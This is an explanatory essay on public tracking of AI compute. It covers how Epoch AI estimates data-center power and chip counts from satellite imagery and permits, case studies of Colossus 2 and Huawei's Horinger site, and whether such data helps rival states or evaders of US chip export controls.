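# Does public tracking of AI compute help rivals or intensify races?

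## What is made public about AI compute, and how accurate is it?

Companies train and run AI systems on specialized chips, which they install by the tens or hundreds of thousands in large data centers. "Compute" usually means both the capacity of these chips and the amount of calculation done with them. Several research groups and firms now estimate how much compute exists, where it is and who holds it. The owners disclose some of this themselves. Much of the rest comes from outsiders who work from satellite photographs, building permits and financial accounts. Public tracking means openly publishing these outside estimates. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether public tracking does more good or harm.

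A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and researchers measure the size of a training run (the process in which a model learns from data) in FLOP. Chip speeds vary widely, so trackers convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed. Epoch AI sets one H100e at 1.979 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second. A cluster is a group of AI chips networked to work together, usually on one site. Epoch AI defines a data center as one or more buildings with a common chip owner or operator, usually less than 10 km apart. The buildings don't have to be networked together, so a large data center is not always one large cluster.

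The dispute is about three kinds of data. Locations are the addresses and layouts of particular sites. A compute stock is the total capacity that a company or country holds at a given date. A training-run size is the number of FLOP used to train one model. These are easy to confuse because anyone can calculate one from another with a few assumptions. For example, a stock of 100,000 H100e running at its theoretical peak would perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. But no real system runs at its peak for a month, and an owner may use the time to serve customers instead of training models, so the stock gives little more than an upper limit on the size of a training run.

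### The trackers and what they give away

The fullest free source is Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021 that lets anyone download and reuse its data. It opened its database of AI data centers in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub. When the database listed 96 sites, Epoch AI gave the power, compute, cost and country of each, along with sources and a link to the underlying spreadsheet. It gave a street address for 82 sites, named an owner of the chips for 86 and a user for 71, and marked these names as "confident", "likely" or "speculative". Each site also has a detailed, dated timeline. In one entry, Epoch AI compares the number of cars parked beside different buildings to judge which are in use.

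Estimates of compute stocks start from chip sales and make little use of satellite images. Epoch's database of January 2026 put the world total above 15 million H100 equivalents. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, published by The Decoder, reports that the figures rest on financial reports and analysts' estimates, since exact sales numbers are often missing. Other free tables divide the chips among owners and users. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The table of users covers only the leading AI developers and gives a 90% interval for each estimate.

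A database of training runs covers more than 3,200 models going back to 1950. Epoch AI's summary of its findings lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That may be out of date, since the same summary still lists a former record holder as the largest data center.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also tracks data centers by satellite but sells its model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Individual figures from the paid model have become public. In *Data Centers 2026*, the industry newsletter Data Center Richness repeated SemiAnalysis's figure of more than a gigawatt for Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, including about 500 megawatts (MW) for AI.

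Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, publishes a map of data centers called the Open Source Data Center Atlas. The websites Data Center Map and Baxtel compile similar maps from permits and news, and Google publishes a directory of its own sites. The Federation of American Scientists warned that such listings vary in completeness and accuracy. Academic researchers who study the electricity use and emissions of data centers have also compiled lists, and have checked some of them against satellite images. These maps and lists mostly give locations, while Epoch's database also gives the number of chips at each site.

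### From a photograph to a number of chips

Epoch AI already had the data center in Abilene, Texas, on an older list of clusters, so finding it took no effort. Oracle owns the chips there and OpenAI uses them, as part of a project called Stargate. For other sites, the search usually begins with a news story or a company announcement. After The New York Times mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. To tell a data center from a warehouse, they look for cooling equipment outside the walls or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

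Next they count the cooling units. This works because the electricity that goes into the chips comes out as heat, and something has to carry the heat away. High-resolution images of Abilene, with pixels of 30 cm or less, show rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which the analysts recognize as air-cooled chillers. From the specifications of hundreds of commercial products they have worked out how cooling capacity rises with the number and size of fans. Two formulas lead from there to power:

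IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the most power that the servers, storage and network equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole facility's power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. In spring 2026, when two buildings were operating at Abilene, Epoch listed 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW in total, which reflects the assumed PUE of 1.4.

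The number of chips follows from the IT power, provided one knows what kind of chips they are:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover ordinary processors, memory, networking and anything else on the same power supply. Companies sometimes announce the type of chip, but more often Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying one quarter before the building opened. The inference can rest on small differences, as in one of the entries for Abilene. The building had the same design as before but slightly larger chillers, so the analysts assumed it held the same number of servers, each using slightly more power. That fitted Nvidia's B300, whose sales were rising at the time, so Epoch AI entered 100,800 of them, labelled "estimate".

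The two buildings of spring 2026 had an estimated peak of 5.04 × 10^20 operations per second. The last conversion divides this by 1.979 × 10^15 to get 254,674 H100e, though the estimate is not accurate to six digits.

Permits and company statements provide a check on estimates of a data center's power. Diesel generators pollute, so American data centers normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the generators and their capacity. Owners often install enough generators to carry the full load, though less consistently at the largest new sites. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six figures for total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. The agreement is reassuring, but some of the figures came from Epoch's own cooling and chip models, so they aren't six independent measurements.

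### How far off the estimates are

Epoch AI says that a cooling unit's actual capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what its cooling model predicts, depending on how hard the operator runs the unit. The model has done better in practice. In the two cases where Epoch learned the true cooling capacity, the estimate was nearly perfect. Where it had some other reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. However, Epoch notes in a footnote that the largest error used to be higher and that it tuned the model partly on those same reference data. The 77% to 118% range therefore shows how well the model fits data used to tune it, and the model could do worse on a new site.

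According to the same documentation, estimates of total IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site listed at 500 MW, that means there is about a one in five chance that the true figure falls outside the range of 357 to 700 MW. In an earlier note, Epoch AI reported only that the cooling model's estimates had come within a factor of 1.5 of the available reference points, without giving a probability.

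Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors than these. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, their model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which Epoch AI rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size. For xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists reported that Epoch's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published expectation of 300 MW. It called this "in line", which is a generous description of so wide a range, and the report's author had worked on Epoch's project as a fellow.

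Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, shows both the strength of the method and the judgment that goes into it. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 m across, and the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, converts to almost exactly the same number. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW of IT power per building, while the formula alone would give at least 175 MW, even with an overhead as high as 1.2. The published figure therefore did not come directly from the fan count. Presumably the analysts assumed a lot of spare cooling or gave more weight to other evidence.

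These ranges are all for power, but most arguments about AI concern compute, which depends as much on the type of chip as on the megawatts. Epoch AI's timeline lists 79 MW for both the first and third buildings at Omaha. Epoch AI estimates 40,000 H100e for the first and 111,000 for the third because it assumes the third has newer chips. A wrong guess about the chip generation could therefore make the compute estimate wrong by a factor of nearly three, even if the power figure were exactly right.

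Even "current" figures can include a forecast. The newest high-resolution image of the Omaha site was from May 2026, when the third building was almost finished. Epoch AI assumed that the building began operating on June 30 and raised the site's current compute from 88,000 to 199,000 H100e. More than half of the new total therefore depended on an event that nobody outside had observed. Low-resolution images come about every three days, weather permitting, but Epoch AI describes the high-resolution ones as sporadic.

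### What the trackers cover and what they miss

Public coverage of AI data centers has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, or roughly 15% of what chip makers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites by early August 2026. In mid-September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. By the end of November, Epoch AI counted 99 sites with a total of 15.7 GW of IT power.

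The percentages are less certain than the site counts because they divide one estimate by another. For December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. The rise from 44 to 46% is small compared with that range. The interval also implies that 21 to 70% of the world's AI compute is at sites the database does not list.

Some of the gap is deliberate, because Epoch mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and adds the biggest first, but much of it is not. Sites under 100 MW get less news coverage and are harder to recognize from above, and together they could hold a significant amount of compute. Operators can also put chips into existing commercial buildings, where, as the Federation of American Scientists noted, the equipment that usually identifies a data center may not be visible. According to the study,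 analysts probably could not find even very large data centers from images alone without already having some idea of where to look. If that is right, coverage depends as much on public records and news reports as on satellite images, and it will be thinnest in countries that publish little. Globaia, which built a map called *The Build-out* from Epoch's data, pointed out that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese and attributed this to what open sources can verify. Epoch's older list of clusters had the same weakness. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) estimated that the list captured about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China.

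Satellite images don't show the chips inside a data center, even when its location is well known. In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellites were therefore of limited use for tracking the spread of compute, since the type of chip, the quantity and the power draw are all hard to extract from images. The Federation of American Scientists, which reported their argument, accepted that the hardware is invisible but defended using the images to follow construction and make broad estimates of capacity. For some buildings, even a broad estimate of capacity is difficult. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside and can house tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips, though Epoch AI expects such designs to become less viable as chips draw more power.

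Photographs also can't establish who uses the machines. AI developers rent capacity from cloud companies under contracts that are often secret, and the entry for Omaha lists Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user of Google's own chips. Nor do photographs reveal whether the chips at a site are training a new model, answering customers' questions or sitting idle, so the size of a training run can't be determined from imagery alone.

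### The claims for and against

Critics of public tracking say that it shows rival states how much compute a country has, helps smugglers get around export controls on chips, exposes data centers to attack, and spurs competitors to build faster. Defenders say that it lets citizens and governments check what companies are building, and that shared figures could one day support agreements between rivals who do not trust each other. The Federation of American Scientists recommended that state governments and civil society groups in the United States use satellite imagery to hold developers to their permits, and that international organizations use it as one way to check that parties to a future AI agreement keep their promises.

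## What can a rival learn from public compute data that it does not already know?

A fair test of public tracking compares what a rival knows after a figure is published with what it would have known otherwise. The difference is the publication's marginal information, and critics can blame the publisher only for that. Most complaints about public tracking assume that the rival learns something from the figure, but often it already knew the figure or could have found it out for a few hundred dollars.

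A rival can gather information about locations cheaply. Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Abilene campus covers about 3.5 square kilometers, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A new image of the whole campus should therefore cost between $50 and a couple of thousand dollars, which is less than the cost of paying someone who can interpret it.

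However, this test can understate how much several trackers reveal together. The largest known AI data center is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceX, the rocket company that acquired xAI in February 2026. Data Center Map's *xAI Colossus 2* gives its address and a planned maximum of 350,000 chips, and Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists about 1,300 MW of generating capacity. Each publisher can claim that its own page adds almost nothing to what the others provide, and each may well be right, but readers would know much less if all of them stopped. A tracker deciding whether to publish one more page should therefore consider what that page adds, while a government deciding whether to restrict the whole practice should consider what all the pages reveal together.

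### Four readers

A public map of gigawatt AI campuses probably tells the Chinese government very little. Major powers have their own satellites, intercepts and other instruments for watching other states, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. Epoch AI's analysts can see the chillers at Abilene in images that anyone can buy, and a state with reconnaissance satellites can photograph the same chillers itself. A gigawatt campus is also very hard to hide. About 3,000 people were working at Abilene in July 2025, and the cooling equipment has to stand in the open air. Epoch AI therefore calls the common analogy with the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the atomic bomb, "somewhat inapt". Nobody outside the Chinese government knows what its analysts have on file, but they are unlikely to have missed a building site of this size.

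Compute stocks are harder for any government to measure, because satellites can't count chips in rented racks or a smuggler's warehouse. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, includes the hope that Washington secretly has a credible figure of its own. This suggests that even a well-equipped state might learn from a public estimate of compute stocks.

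A smaller state without spy satellites can buy the images, but it probably employs nobody who can tell a condenser from a cooling tower, so it learns a lot from a free dataset in which this work is already done. Electricity limits what it can do with that knowledge. Epoch AI expected American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, and 30 GW is about a quarter of Japan's power generation capacity and half of France's. Most countries without spy satellites are poorer than either, so their governments can find out how far behind they are but can't respond by building data centers on the same scale.

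A competing company that spends tens of billions of dollars on a site can afford SemiAnalysis's data-center model. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, made a similar argument in defense of its free database. He told 404 Media that insiders have a lot of proprietary data and many other people don't, TechSpot reported. If he is right, the companies that gain most from the free database are those that couldn't afford the paid model, and few of them can build a rival campus.

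A lone individual learns the most because they start with almost nothing. They can find out in an afternoon, for free, who owns Colossus 2, who rents it and how much it is likely to grow. Its address was already available in a commercial directory. So the readers best able to compete with the United States seem to learn the least. That conclusion suits the trackers, but critics have a good reply to it.

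### The mosaic effect at Colossus 2

Facts that are harmless individually can become sensitive when combined, which is known as the mosaic effect. Epoch AI puts a site's owner, tenants, chip types and completion dates in a single entry, and its team checks every data point. A foreign analyst who uses the entry doesn't have to search for these facts and can also see the timing, which is easy to miss when the facts are scattered.

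Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated on August 12, 2026, lists 1,112,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) and 946 MW of IT power. SpaceX's AI division owns the chips and shares them with Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes programming tools. Epoch AI projected 1,824,000 H100e and 1,531 MW for early 2027. The entry draws on five high-resolution images and six written sources, including a Wall Street Journal profile, a local utility's update on power requests and a chip count given by Elon Musk.

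An analyst in Beijing who had never seen this entry could still read the most useful of the six written sources, the prospectus that SpaceX filed with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It gives the owner's own chip counts, which are better than anything a photograph of the roof could provide. In its *S-1/A* (2026), SpaceX reports that the first cluster at the site has about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW, and took 91 days to bring online. The second, with 110,000 GB300 processors and 220 MW, took 64 days. SpaceX also announces a next phase of at least 220,000 more GB300s and over 400 MW, and includes a captioned picture of the facility.

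SpaceX removed the construction cost per megawatt from its IPO filing but left in the size of the site. An earlier draft put the first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, while the later version only describes construction costs as "considerably lower than industry benchmarks". Whatever the reason for the change, a competitor would probably have found the cost more useful than the size, because the cost shows how well the builder works and Epoch's satellite images couldn't have supplied it.

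Epoch's entry mostly adds dates to what the prospectus discloses. SpaceX describes the next phase without saying when it will be finished. Epoch's analysts compared the plan with the cooling equipment, which could support about 850 MW, and the power equipment, which could support about 900 MW, and concluded that the phase was complete by June 15, 2026. They also estimated that, with the coolers they expect for the third building, the site would have about 1,390 MW of cooling and would need mobile coolers to reach 1.5 GW. Intelligence services employ analysts to make judgments like these, which Epoch publishes for free.

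The critics have a point about timing. SpaceX names Grok-5 among the models in training at Colossus 2, and a rival who knows when more chips come online can guess roughly when a stronger model might follow. But a state with its own satellites can work out when the coolers appeared, quite possibly more precisely than Epoch AI can with five images. Forecasts are a harder case because satellites can't show future construction. In a list of planned sites from November 6, 2026, Epoch AI projected that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. But such forecasts depend heavily on building plans and company announcements, which a rival can also read.

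The remaining benefit to a rival is saved labor. A large intelligence service could easily work through six documents and five pictures, and a modest team could handle even a hundred such entries. The saving could still matter if it frees good analysts for questions that public data can't answer, such as what Anthropic does with its share of the site. But the service would still have to check Epoch's power estimates, because some will be well off and it would need to find out which ones.

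### What the Horinger study told Washington and the public

Horinger is a district of Inner Mongolia where Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs a large data center. The public knew much less about this site than about Colossus 2. Baxtel's *Huawei*, a directory page, lists the site's distance from its neighbors to a hundredth of a mile but lists 0 MW for the operator. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI published a study of the site by Ben Cottier and a database entry. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of IT power.

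Epoch's analysts used their usual method and found four densely cooled buildings with a capacity of 286 MW, three of them in operation, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. They estimated that these three held about 105,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They checked the capacity against the substation, rated at 304 MW, and the backup generators, rated at 230 MW.

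The 81,000 figure also depends on a Chinese statistic. Epoch AI multiplied each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the Horinger development zone. If Huawei fills all its own racks, the site would have about 107,000 H100e, and pictures of the roof might not show which figure is right.

Epoch AI's summary of the study put Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2, comparing Horinger's 81,000 H100e with the 1,112,000 in the August entry for Colossus 2. By November 30, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100e but had not changed its estimate for Horinger, whose share therefore fell to about 5.5%. On Epoch's figures, the American site had gained more than four times Horinger's capacity in under four months.

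Horinger had 18% of the power that Colossus 2 had in August but only 7% of the compute, so Colossus 2 got about 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt. This agrees with a SemiAnalysis figure, quoted by Xataka, that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient. Xataka concluded that chips limit China more than electricity does. One site is weak evidence about a whole country, but a separate Epoch AI study of Huawei's production also supports that conclusion. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

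The study also lets readers check official claims. Local authorities report 62 data-center projects in the zone, at various stages, and about 146,000 petaflops of AI computing (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second), according to El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026). Epoch's estimate for Huawei's site alone is 160,000 petaflops in eight-bit operations, more than the official figure for the entire zone. Both figures can be right if the authorities count 16-bit operations, which these chips perform at about half the speed. Huawei would then have a little over half of the zone's AI computing. This is a guess, because El Español doesn't say which kind of operation the authorities count.

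The test of whether public data tells a rival anything new also applies to Washington. The United States has excellent satellites, and its intelligence agencies presumably knew about the buildings at Horinger before Epoch AI did. The agencies may have learned something from the conversion to chips, but the main beneficiaries were legislators, journalists and voters without access to secret reports. Epoch AI's timeline, for example, shows them three buildings coming into operation between June 2025 and August 2026, and Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

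Huawei also learned how outside analysts can tell which buildings are working. Epoch AI explains that it recognized them by colored streaks on moving fans and, in one case, by the cars parked in front. A company that wanted to confuse analysts would now know to hide these signs.

### Training-run sizes

A training-run size is a different kind of secret, because no satellite can photograph it. Its main use to a competitor is as proof that a certain budget is enough. If a developer reaches some capability with a known number of FLOP, a rival can work out how long its own chips would need:

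Training time = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved)

Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, by Epoch's estimate, and used the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips. If each H100 performs 10^15 16-bit operations per second and the run achieves 40% of that, a rival with the same number of chips would need about 145 days to match it. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost around $700 million. From these figures, a manager who wasn't sure such a run was possible can learn that it has been done and estimate a budget to propose to the board.

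The figure shows only that the budget was sufficient, and later developers may need less. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by, say, a factor of three each year, the same capability would take 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP a year later. The total also doesn't show how the developer divided the compute between pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, and post-training, in which it improves through feedback and practice on problems. A competitor could match the total and still produce a much worse model.

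Training compute can be a misleading guide to which model is better. Someone who used it to rank OpenAI's recent models would have wrongly put GPT-4.5 above its successor, GPT-5. According to a copy of Epoch's data in *Power & grid demand*, GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train and GPT-5 about 6 × 10^25, less than a sixth as much.

That drop is also a reason to think some FLOP figures are worth hiding. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold per year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), so anyone can guess the size of the next big run by multiplying the last one by four. A competitor learns little from a figure that confirms the guess, but something valuable from one far below it, which suggests that the developer has found something better to do than make the run bigger.

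OpenAI stopped publishing such details with GPT-4. In its technical report of March 2023, the company withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for the moment, though he expected safety to matter more later. The secrecy didn't hide the rough size of the run for long. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI likely used 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, with a combined peak of about 7.5 × 10^18 operations per second. At a third of that speed for three months, they would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders can't be sure of the duration or the speed, so the company still protected the exact number and, more importantly, the training method.

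In 2025 and 2026, leading American developers have been more willing to reveal how much compute they have than how much went into a model. SpaceX's account of Colossus 2 gives numbers of chips, megawatts and the name of the next model, but not the number of operations (FLOP) used to train it. The company does expect future models to grow toward "multiple trillions of parameters", the adjustable numbers inside a model. This helps a little in estimating training compute, since training a model that uses all its parameters at once takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of text, but the prospectus passage doesn't give the amount of text. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes how analysts estimate the number of chips OpenAI has from the company's annual power figures and Nvidia's sales mix. They can't work out from this how much compute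 went into a single training run.

Commercial interest probably explains much of this pattern. A large stock of compute impresses investors and customers, and SpaceX was selling shares when it published its numbers. The size of a training run impresses fewer people and is more useful to competitors.

### Does the more open country lose?

The asymmetry argument is that public tracking favors whichever country is more closed. American companies file prospectuses, apply for permits and talk to reporters, and trackers combine these sources into a detailed picture of American compute. China publishes less and has largely stopped entering its fastest machines in international supercomputer rankings. Beijing can therefore learn much more from public tracking about American compute than Americans can learn about China's.

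Rivals certainly don't have equally clear pictures of each other's compute. ChinaTalk estimated that China had access to 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models would need, gave nearly the same number. Even so, ChinaTalk claimed confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

But much of this uncertainty comes from compute that Chinese firms use remotely in data centers abroad, not from Chinese secrecy. This remote compute is the largest single part of the estimate, at about 1 million H100e, and it could be anywhere from 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, and none would answer. If American companies disclosed more about this, Washington would know more about how much compute Chinese firms use.

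China also discloses more about its compute than the argument implies. Epoch AI dated the next building at Horinger partly from a local government notice that Huawei had completed a filing. Huawei presented its chip roadmap at an engineering conference. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's estimates imply for chips inside China. TechNode (2026) also reported, from unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia and use them to serve customers, with no current plans for training.

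Some of what China publishes is boasting, and outside estimates are especially useful in those cases. In August 2026, the Chinese energy company Envision announced that its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab had begun operating. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reported that the company called it the largest single AI computing facility in the world, with a planned 2 GW and room for a million chips. SemiAnalysis visited in September and found that Envision had built the first 120 MW and planned up to 800 MW of IT capacity by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. The 2 GW may refer to a later stage, so the announcement wasn't necessarily false, but an American official who had read only the announcement could easily have overestimated how much capacity was already running.

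Critics who call public tracking a net loss would need to show that ending it would leave Beijing noticeably worse informed, and that Beijing would lose more than American readers would. If Epoch AI deleted its American entries, SpaceX's prospectus would still be public and China would still have its satellites. Beijing would lose some convenient dates and have to do some extra work. If Epoch deleted its Chinese entries too, many Americans would lose the only detailed account of Horinger they are allowed to read.

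A critic could answer that Epoch AI should publish only its data on Chinese sites. This is probably the best version of the argument, since it would keep most of the benefit and remove most of the harm. One difficulty is that outsiders need the American sites to test the method. At Colossus 2, Epoch's cooling estimates were consistent with the power figures in SpaceX's filing, whereas at Horinger the checks were a substation and some generators. Epoch could run those tests privately, but readers would then have to trust its claim that the method works.

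The argument that public tracking causes a net loss looks weak for locations and stocks, but it is stronger for training runs. The United States has most of the leading developers, and an exact FLOP figure for an unusually efficient model could be new to every rival, including those with satellites. But public trackers rarely have such a figure, and a leak from inside a developer would be a more likely source.

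## Does publication help those who evade chip export controls?

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and some buyers and dealers evade the restrictions. A rival government wants to know how much compute its competitor has, while a smuggler mostly wants to know whether anyone has noticed the smuggling. A figure that is useless to Beijing could still help a dealer in a third country, so defenders of public tracking need a separate argument about smugglers.

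### What the controls cover in late 2026

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire, describes the goal as hindering China's ability to develop and run AI models at scale. McGuire worked on technology policy at the White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Nvidia designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, and a year after the ban the United States tightened the rules to cover the first of these. The next one, the H20, stayed on sale until April 2025. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s.

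President Trump relaxed the policy in December 2025 by agreeing to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, began reviewing applications for such chips case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including that shipments to China may not exceed half of what goes to American customers for domestic use and that an independent tester in the United States must check the chips first.

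Beijing was also an obstacle. By mid-May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy H200s but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). One source said the firms had pulled back after guidance from their own government. Nvidia then made some sales, reporting $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to October 25, but about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On November 17 Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China. The company gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

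Chinese firms could also legally rent chips they weren't allowed to own, if the chips were in someone else's data center. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. Sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center worldwide that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a license. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to that list, with an exception for preapproved companies. The rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration never enforced.

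The threshold of 12 million is low, equal to only about 760 H100e. It is measured in total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800. At the density that Epoch AI estimated for Abilene, 760 H100e would need about 0.6 MW of IT power.

### What evaders could learn from the trackers

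Epoch AI says that it often misses sites under 100 MW, and critics worry that trackers thereby reveal how large a cluster can be before anyone notices it. But the legal threshold is about 0.6 MW, more than a hundred times lower, and a dealer could guess without a database that nobody will spot a site that small from space. The threshold also applies to the compute that Chinese customers use, not to the size of the building. A well-known gigawatt campus could cross it by renting 760 H100e to them, and the site would look the same from above. Inspectors need contracts and customer lists to detect this, and trackers seldom have either.

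Trackers also publish their methods. Huawei can learn from Epoch's study of Horinger which signs show that a building is operating, but smugglers have less to learn from it because investigators catch them by other means. For example, American officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and made an on-site check with the Singaporean authorities in June, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The Commerce and Justice departments themselves published these steps in November 2026, amid criticism that they had failed to restrict the company. Smugglers probably learned more about detection from that statement than from any of the trackers' explanations of their methods.

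Naming intermediaries is riskier. A dealer named in a report learns that someone is watching, and its customers may move to a dealer nobody has named. The damage depends on timing. Agents interviewed a Megaspeed executive during the check in June 2025, and Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list the same month, so an article published after that couldn't have tipped it off. An article published a few months earlier might have given the company time to hide records before the check. Outside researchers usually can't know whether an investigation is under way, so they can't tell whether publishing would alert its target.

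But sellers read the same reports. The November rule applies when a seller knows, or has reason to know, that a data center will serve Chinese companies above the threshold. If a public database already lists ByteDance as the main tenant of a site, the seller will presumably find it harder to claim it didn't know. Companies that want to stay within the law have reacted quickly to the rule. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI canceled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. A public record of who rents what helps such companies follow the rules, but it will do little to deter a dealer who already falsifies paperwork.

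Defenders also say that public research gives investigators leads, which is plausible but hard to demonstrate. On November 15, 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell complained to the Commerce Secretary about Megaspeed and cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. Commerce announced its new rule the next day. But officials can't have drafted the rule overnight, and Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. The reports may have added political pressure, but the dates don't show that they prompted the rule or the investigation.

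Trackers can also learn from smuggling cases. ChinaTalk first estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 240,000 H100s into China in 2025. It raised the estimate to 312,000 after news that executives of the server maker Supermicro had allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. A 30% revision after one news story suggests that trackers don't have a good view of the smuggling routes. Some investigations may still have begun with a public report without this becoming known, since an agency that got a useful tip from one would have little reason to announce it.

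ChinaTalk's estimate of all smuggling up to the end of 2025 is even less precise, at about 452,000 H100e with a 90% range from 193,500 to 1,345,000. A number like that is little help to evaders looking for safe routes or to investigators deciding which routes to close.

### Public numbers in the licensing debate

Public estimates have been more useful in arguments about what the government should license. One reason Trump agreed to H200 sales was a concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia, which would make the controls less effective. McGuire used public figures to argue that it wasn't. The Commerce Department had said that China would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000, and SemiAnalysis said 200,000 to 300,000. McGuire doubled the highest of these to 800,000 and found that Huawei would still produce only about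 5% as much computing power as Nvidia that year, falling to 2% in 2027. Doubling the estimate was a sensible way to allow for its uncertainty.

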